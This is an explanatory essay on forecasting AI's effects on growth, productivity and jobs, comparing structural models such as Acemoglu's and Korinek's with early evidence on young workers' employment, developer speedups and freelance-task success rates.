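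They suggest that a forecaster first ask how much richer people will be by some date, and only then work out the growth rate. Small-sounding differences in growth become very large:

| Growth a year | Source | Size of the economy after ten years |
|---|---|---|
| 2% | Recent trend | 1.2 times today's |
| 4–5% | Moll and Imas's "more reasonable baseline" | 1.5 to 1.6 times |
| 10–15% | Amodei | 2.6 to 4 times |
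| 30% | Aschenbrenner | 14 times |

### Acemoglu's calculation

The MIT economist Daron Acemoglu published a short structural forecast in 2024. It multiplies four numbers, which MIT Stone Center's *Forecasting the Impacts of AI on Productivity* sets beside those of other economists:

- **Exposure:** AI could affect tasks worth 20% of GDP.
- **Adoption:** Within ten years, firms will find it profitable to use AI on 23% of those tasks.
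- **Saving:** Where they use it, labour costs fall by 27%.
- **Labour share:** Labour makes up 53.5% of the cost of those tasks.

The product is 0.20 × 0.23 × 0.27 × 0.535 = 0.0066, so TFP rises by 0.66% over ten years, or 0.07 percentage points a year. If the economy otherwise grew by 2% a year, this would make it 23% larger after a decade instead of 22%.

In 2024 Philippe Aghion and Simon Bunel used Acemoglu's formula with higher inputs. In 2026 a group of economists working with Anthropic used a similar formula for three scenarios of AI in 2030. *Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI* (Korinek, Jones and colleagues, 2026) describes the full model.

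| Input | Acemoglu | Aghion and Bunel | Korinek, modest | Korinek, substantial | Korinek, extreme |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exposure | 20% | 60% | 20% | 30% | 50% |
| Adoption | 23% | 50% | 20% | 40% | 60% |
| Saving | 27% | 40% | 0.30 | 0.45 | 0.80 |
| Labour share | 53.5% | 57% | 60% | 60% | 60% |
| Product | 0.66% | 6.8% | 0.7% | 3.2% | 14.4% |
| Period | 10 years | 10 years | 6 years | 6 years | 6 years |

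(Korinek and colleagues express the saving as a fall in the log of costs, so 0.80 is a cut of 55%. Their full model gives slightly smaller totals for the larger scenarios.)

The extreme scenario's result is 22 times Acemoglu's, although none of its inputs is more than three times his. Economists who disagree moderately about each step can therefore reach very different totals. The 2026 inputs are assumptions about 2030, not measurements of what AI can do now, and the modest set is almost the same as Acemoglu's.

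AI's effect on GDP is larger than its effect on TFP because higher productivity also attracts investment. Axios' *New research sketches out how AI might reshape the economy* (2026) puts the GDP gains by 2030 at 1.6%, 8.3% and 32%.

The formula also shows how much a driver extrapolation depends on adoption. If firms used AI on every exposed task in the extreme scenario, TFP would rise by 24% (0.5 × 1 × 0.8 × 0.6) instead of 14%. That is 3.6 points a year over six years. Double-digit annual growth would require something the formula leaves out, such as a huge rise in investment or AI that speeds up research.

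### When AI does the research

The post *Contra Acemoglu on AI* criticises Acemoglu for claiming to cover AI's whole effect on the economy while dismissing its effect on research in one sentence. It argues that greater use of computing in research could double productivity growth, even if nothing more dramatic happens.

A simple model of research shows what is at stake. Call the level of technology *A* and the amount of research effort *R*, and suppose that

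growth rate of technology = *c* × *R* ÷ *A*^*β*

where *c* is a constant and *β* measures how much harder new ideas become to find as technology advances. When people do the research, *R* can grow only about as fast as the number of researchers. If AI does it, better technology could pay for more computing and so more research. If *R* rises in proportion to *A*, the growth rate becomes *c* × *A*^(1−*β*).

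With a *β* of 0.5, each doubling of technology raises the growth rate by 41%, for example from 2% to 2.8%, and growth keeps accelerating. With a *β* of 2, each doubling halves the growth rate, for example from 2% to 1%. Automating research can therefore produce either explosive growth or a burst that fades. Past estimates of *β* come from research done by people and may not apply to automated research.

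Full automation is a second route to explosive growth. In an ordinary economy, doubling the number of machines raises output by perhaps a third, because there aren't twice as many workers to use them. If machines can do all the work, doubling them doubles output, and the new output can pay for more machines.

In *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*, Karger, Kuusela and colleagues (2026) review the field and describe both trend-extrapolation and structural models. They report that Ege Erdil and Tamay Besiroglu estimate about a 50% chance of explosive growth by 2100 if AI that can broadly replace human labour arrives.

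### When some tasks stay hard

In other models, the work that AI can't do limits growth. Suppose AI takes over half of all tasks at no cost, and every product needs both halves in fixed proportions. All the workers can move to the remaining half, which doubles the labor there and so doubles output. Output can't more than double, however good AI becomes at its half. If the change takes 15 years, growth averages 4.7% a year and then falls back.

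The fixed proportions make this example pessimistic, because people could buy more of whatever became cheap. But as goods become cheaper, people often spend a larger share of their income on the things that still need human labour, a pattern economists call Baumol's cost disease. Karger and colleagues cite a model that includes this effect and gives TFP gains of 0.25–0.6 points a year.

Moll and Imas argue that double-digit growth requires five assumptions to hold together. AI has to automate work quickly across the whole economy, people have to keep spending on what it automates, and somebody has to buy the extra output and invest in producing it. AI-driven cyber incidents must not destroy much of the gain, and automated research has to make technology grow explosively. Needing all five lowers the odds, but the assumptions are linked, since firms would probably adopt AI faster if it were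 good enough to transform research. Moll and Imas consider growth above 10% extremely unlikely within 10–15 years, and have bet that income per person will grow by less than 15% in every year through 2033.

### Forecasts of jobs

The same three approaches give very different forecasts of employment. An outcome extrapolation assumes the share of adults in work will stay the same. That assumption has been more accurate than every past forecast of mass job loss. Amodei's warning in 2025 that unemployment could reach 10–20% within five years is closer to a driver extrapolation. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, predicted that "whole classes of jobs" would disappear, but gave no number or date.

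In Korinek and colleagues' structural model, AI displaces workers, who then have to search for jobs in other occupations. Unemployment depends on how fast AI displaces them and how long the search takes.

| Forecast | Claim for 2030 |
|---|---|
| Expert panel, 2025 | White-collar employment grows by 2% |
| Korinek, modest scenario | Unemployment rises by a tenth of a point |
| Korinek, substantial scenario | Unemployment rises to 4.6% |
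| Korinek, extreme scenario | Unemployment rises to nearly 12% |
| Amodei, 2025 | Unemployment could reach 10–20% |

The first row comes from a summary of an expert survey by Wladawsky-Berger (2025). Amodei's figure appears only in the extreme scenario of his own company's economists, and that scenario has no probability attached. The scenario also assumes that AI creates essentially no new jobs to replace the ones it takes, according to Fortune's *Anthropic's new research maps three wildly different futures for the AI economy* (2026).

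### What has happened to jobs

None of the forecasts has reached its deadline yet, but there is now a good deal of early evidence. The most detailed is in *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2026), which followed 3.5 to 5 million American employees a month in the records of the payroll company ADP. The paper sorted occupations into five groups by how many of their tasks AI could help with, then compared employment by age.

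Between November 2022, when ChatGPT came out, and June 2026, employment rose by about 6% in the sample as a whole and by about 4% in the most exposed fifth of occupations. Among workers aged 22 to 25, however, it fell by about 11% in the two most exposed fifths and grew by about 10% in the other three. Young people's employment in the exposed jobs was therefore 19% lower than if it had kept pace with the other three fifths (0.89 ÷ 1.10 = 0.81). A year earlier the gap was 15%. Experienced workers showed no comparable gap.

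This gap arose because employers hired fewer young people, not because they dismissed more. Pay changed little. The declines were concentrated in occupations where people mostly use AI to do tasks for them, while employment was flat or rising where they mostly use it to help with their own work.

Brynjolfsson and colleagues don't claim that AI caused the gap. Part of it opened before ChatGPT, it shrinks when they compare occupations with similar levels of education, and it is smaller in national surveys than in the payroll data. Iscenko and Millet (2026) think the whole AI diagnosis is flawed. A Danish study by Anders Humlum and Emilie Vestergaard, which Karger and colleagues describe, found a similar decline among young workers but no strong link to whether their employers had adopted AI. But excluding technology firms or allowing for interest rates doesn't remove the American gap, which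 kept widening long after rates peaked.

Other researchers using public data disagree about how young workers are affected:

- Fairlie and Wu (2026), in *The Early Impacts of AI on Employment among Recent College Graduates*, found no significant rise in graduates' unemployment in summer 2026, compared with earlier summers, older graduates or young people without degrees. Counting people who wanted a job but weren't looking didn't change this.
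- Kaymak (2026), in *Job Finding and Unemployment in the Age of AI*, found that unemployment had risen more in exposed occupations since late 2022, especially among the young, because people took longer to find new jobs.
- Economists at the Dallas Fed, a regional branch of the US central bank, attributed young workers' lower employment mainly to fewer people moving straight from outside the workforce into a job, and not to slow job-finding among the unemployed.

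These results can be compatible, because young people who find fewer jobs in exposed occupations may take other jobs rather than become unemployed. Employment of young people in less exposed occupations grew, and none of the studies suggests widespread layoffs.

A forecaster can also compare employment with its old trend. Irwin and Brown (2026) report in *1m+ missing jobs* that researchers at the Burning Glass Institute and a group called RAISE US extended the growth of white-collar jobs from 2005 to 2019. The trend gives about 33.4 million jobs now, but the actual number is 31.9 million. This gap includes the effects of everything that has changed since 2019, such as higher interest rates and the end of a pandemic hiring boom. Even if AI caused the whole gap, it would amount to less than 1% of American jobs.

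White-collar employment isn't moving toward the expert panel's forecast either. It has fallen by about 700,000, or 2%, since April 2023, so it would have to start growing to end up 2% higher by 2030.

### Developers who thought they were faster

Evidence on productivity is thinner, partly because people judge their own speed badly. In early 2025, METR ran a trial with 16 experienced developers working on open-source projects they knew well, randomly allowing or forbidding AI on each of 246 tasks. The developers expected AI to cut their time by 24% and afterwards believed it had cut it by 20%, but they took 19% longer with it.

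That result quickly went out of date. According to METR's *Progress Report* (2026), newer models speed developers up materially, but the trial method can no longer measure by how much. Some developers didn't want to work without AI, so they declined to take part or withheld tasks they expected it to speed up. If AI halves the time for five of a developer's ten one-hour tasks and doesn't affect the rest, it saves her 25% of her time. If she keeps three of those five tasks out of the study, the measured saving is one hour in seven, or 14%. Developers also now run several AI agents at once, so the time spent on any one task is hard to define.

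Self-reports probably still overstate productivity gains from AI. Todd reports in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* that Anthropic researchers said one model released in 2026 made them twice as productive and the next made them four times as productive. Ryan Greenblatt estimated the gain at 1.6 times.

Even an accurate measure of the speedup on one task overstates the speedup on the whole job. A developer who spends 30% of her week writing code, and learns to do it four times as fast, saves 22.5% of the week. Many jobs include a smaller share of such work. Carollo, Crane and colleagues (2026), economists at the Federal Reserve Board, find in *Artificial Intelligence and the U.S. Economy* that AI's effect on national productivity growth has been small so far. They think the recent pickup in productivity probably reflects causes that predate the spread of generative AI.

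So far the evidence is closest to the lower forecasts. *Forecasts of AI growth extended* (Cunningham, 2025) lists a 2023 estimate from the consultancy McKinsey of 0.1–0.6 percentage points of extra growth a year; Acemoglu's estimate was 0.07. Either effect would be hard to see in national data, which vary by more than that from year to year, so nobody can yet say which estimate was better.

### What a capability score leaves out

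*Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues, 2025) shows how large the gap between a capability and its effect can be. The researchers gave AI agents freelance projects that clients had paid people to do, and counted how often the result was at least as good as the professional's. In October 2025 the best agent succeeded on 2.5% of projects. In November 2026 Anthropic reported 41.3% for its model Claude Fable 5.2.

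A client doesn't know in advance which projects AI will get right, and so has to check the result. A driver extrapolation would leave out this step and forecast that AI is about to take 41% of freelance work. Suppose a freelancer charges $500, checking costs the client $100, and the AI costs almost nothing. If the AI fails, the client still hires the freelancer and spends about $600 in total.

- **At 2.5% success:** the expected cost is 100 + 0.975 × 500 = $588, so the client is better off going straight to the freelancer.
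- **At 41.3% success:** the expected cost is 100 + 0.587 × 500 = $394, so trying the AI first saves 21%.

Trying the AI first saves money once its success rate exceeds the cost of checking its work divided by the freelancer's price, which is 20% here. A client whose checks cost $250 needs a 50% success rate, and so would still go straight to a freelancer. Rising capability can therefore have almost no effect for a while and then a sudden one in work that is cheap to check. The payroll study wouldn't show this, because it covers only full-time employees. Clients' spending on freelancers and freelancers' earnings are the figures to watch.

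### How fast AI spreads

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, made the best-known case for slow effects in their essay *AI as Normal Technology* (2025). They distinguish inventing AI methods from building useful products and from people and organisations adopting them. They expect adoption to take decades because it moves only as fast as organisations, laws and habits change, and to be slowest where mistakes are dangerous, as in medicine. They compare this to the adoption of electric motors. Factory owners gained little from replacing a steam engine with one big motor, and the large gains came only after they redesigned their buildings and routines around many small ones.

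Recent data partly support them. Carollo and colleagues find that AI use is growing rapidly, but most firms use it lightly or not at all. Economists in the Forecasting Research Institute's survey gave similar reasons for expecting slow effects, including the time it takes to build power plants and data centres. In *Thoughts on AI’s Impact on the Labor Market, as of October 2026*, the labour-market analyst Guy Berger (2026) expects a long series of changes that reach different jobs at different times, over years and probably decades. Each change may be quick and painful for the people in that job.

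The best reply is that firms may not have to be rebuilt around AI, as factories were around electric motors. AI that could read the company handbook, ask a colleague what went wrong and redesign workflows would fit into a firm much as a new employee does, and could take on some of the reorganising that slowed earlier technologies. AI also reaches users through computers they already own. Close to half of American workers use it, according to surveys cited by Brynjolfsson and colleagues.

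This reply gets stronger as AI improves, but there is little evidence for it outside software. Moll and Imas accept that an explosion in capabilities has begun, but they reject the comparison with adding a million workers to the economy. Firms that want to use AI fully still need customers, permits and materials. The reply is most convincing for AI companies, which have few such barriers and where METR found that progress had roughly doubled.

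### What panels expect

Forecasting panels mostly expect rapid progress in AI and ordinary growth. Between October 2025 and February 2026, Karger and colleagues asked 69 economists, 52 AI experts, 38 forecasters with outstanding records and 401 members of the public how fast the American economy would grow. The median forecast in every group was 2.5% a year, compared with 2.0% or less in most official forecasts.

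They also asked what would happen if AI progress were "rapid", meaning that by 2030 AI would surpass people at most cognitive and physical tasks. The economists gave this a 14% chance. In that case, they expected growth of 3.5% a year by 2050, with an 80% interval of 1% to 7%, well short of Amodei's figure. They expected the share of adults working or looking for work to fall from 62.6% in 2025 to 59.1% in 2030 and 55% in 2050. They attributed about half of the fall by 2050, equivalent to 10 million jobs, to AI.

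The 14% may be too low. *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (Todd, 2026) scored 18 months of forecasts and found that expert forecasters had underestimated progress the most. In another survey, *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025), the median of 339 experts gave a 20% chance that AI would substantially help to solve a very hard mathematical problem by 2030. By September 2026, Moll and Imas could cite OpenAI's solution of the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous and previously open question about how fluids move.

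Errors in forecasting AI capabilities affect growth forecasts less than one might expect. If the economists raised their chance of rapid progress from 14% to 50% and changed nothing else, their average growth forecast would rise only from 2.5% to about 2.9%. Karger and colleagues found that experts disagreed mostly about what very capable AI would do to the economy, not about how soon it would arrive. Panels have forecast capabilities poorly, and their forecasts of these economic effects have no track record yet. *Clark Says AI Could Lift U.S. GDP to $44 Trillion by 2030* (EconoTimes, October 2026) reports that about 80% of each group in a Forecasting Research Institute survey still expected the end of 2030 to look much like 2026.

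A forecaster who takes both sides seriously might give a 60% chance to growth of 2% a year over the next ten years, a 30% chance to 4.5% and a 10% chance to 10%. The most likely outcome is an economy 22% larger. The average outcome is 46% larger, equivalent to growth of 3.8% a year, because the small chance of very fast growth raises the average so much.

### Signs that people have stopped adapting

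When earlier technologies took over tasks, people moved to new ones. That could stop if AI also took the new tasks. Suppose automation removes 2% of human work each year and new tasks add the same amount. If people do all the new tasks, total employment is steady. If AI does half of them, employment falls by 1% a year and is 26% lower after thirty years. If AI does all of them, employment is 45% lower after thirty years. The employment trend does not change until the share of new tasks going to people changes, so a forecaster should track that share directly.

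| What to watch | If people keep adapting | If the pattern has broken | Evidence in 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| New kinds of work | Firms hire people for it | Firms give it to AI from the start | Employment is flat or rising where AI assists people |
| Experienced workers in exposed jobs | They keep pace with others | They fall behind, as young workers have | No comparable gap |
| People who lose exposed jobs | They find work elsewhere after a delay | Their searches keep getting longer | Searches have become longer |
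| Wages in exposed jobs | They hold up | They fall even without a recession | Little change |

The third row is the least reassuring. In addition to Kaymak, *Worker Types, AI Exposure and the Recent Decline in Job-Finding Rates* (Borovičková and Macaluso, 2026) found larger falls in job-finding among workers in highly exposed occupations. But one or two years of slower job searches could be a delay rather than a permanent change.

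A rise in unemployment alone would not show that the pattern had broken. Econbrowser's *FT-Booth Survey* (2026) describes a survey in which macroeconomists saw a collapse in AI spending as the most likely cause of the next recession. In such a recession, unemployment would rise because AI had disappointed investors, not because it had replaced workers. Output should keep growing as employment falls if AI is replacing workers, but both should fall if the investment boom has ended.
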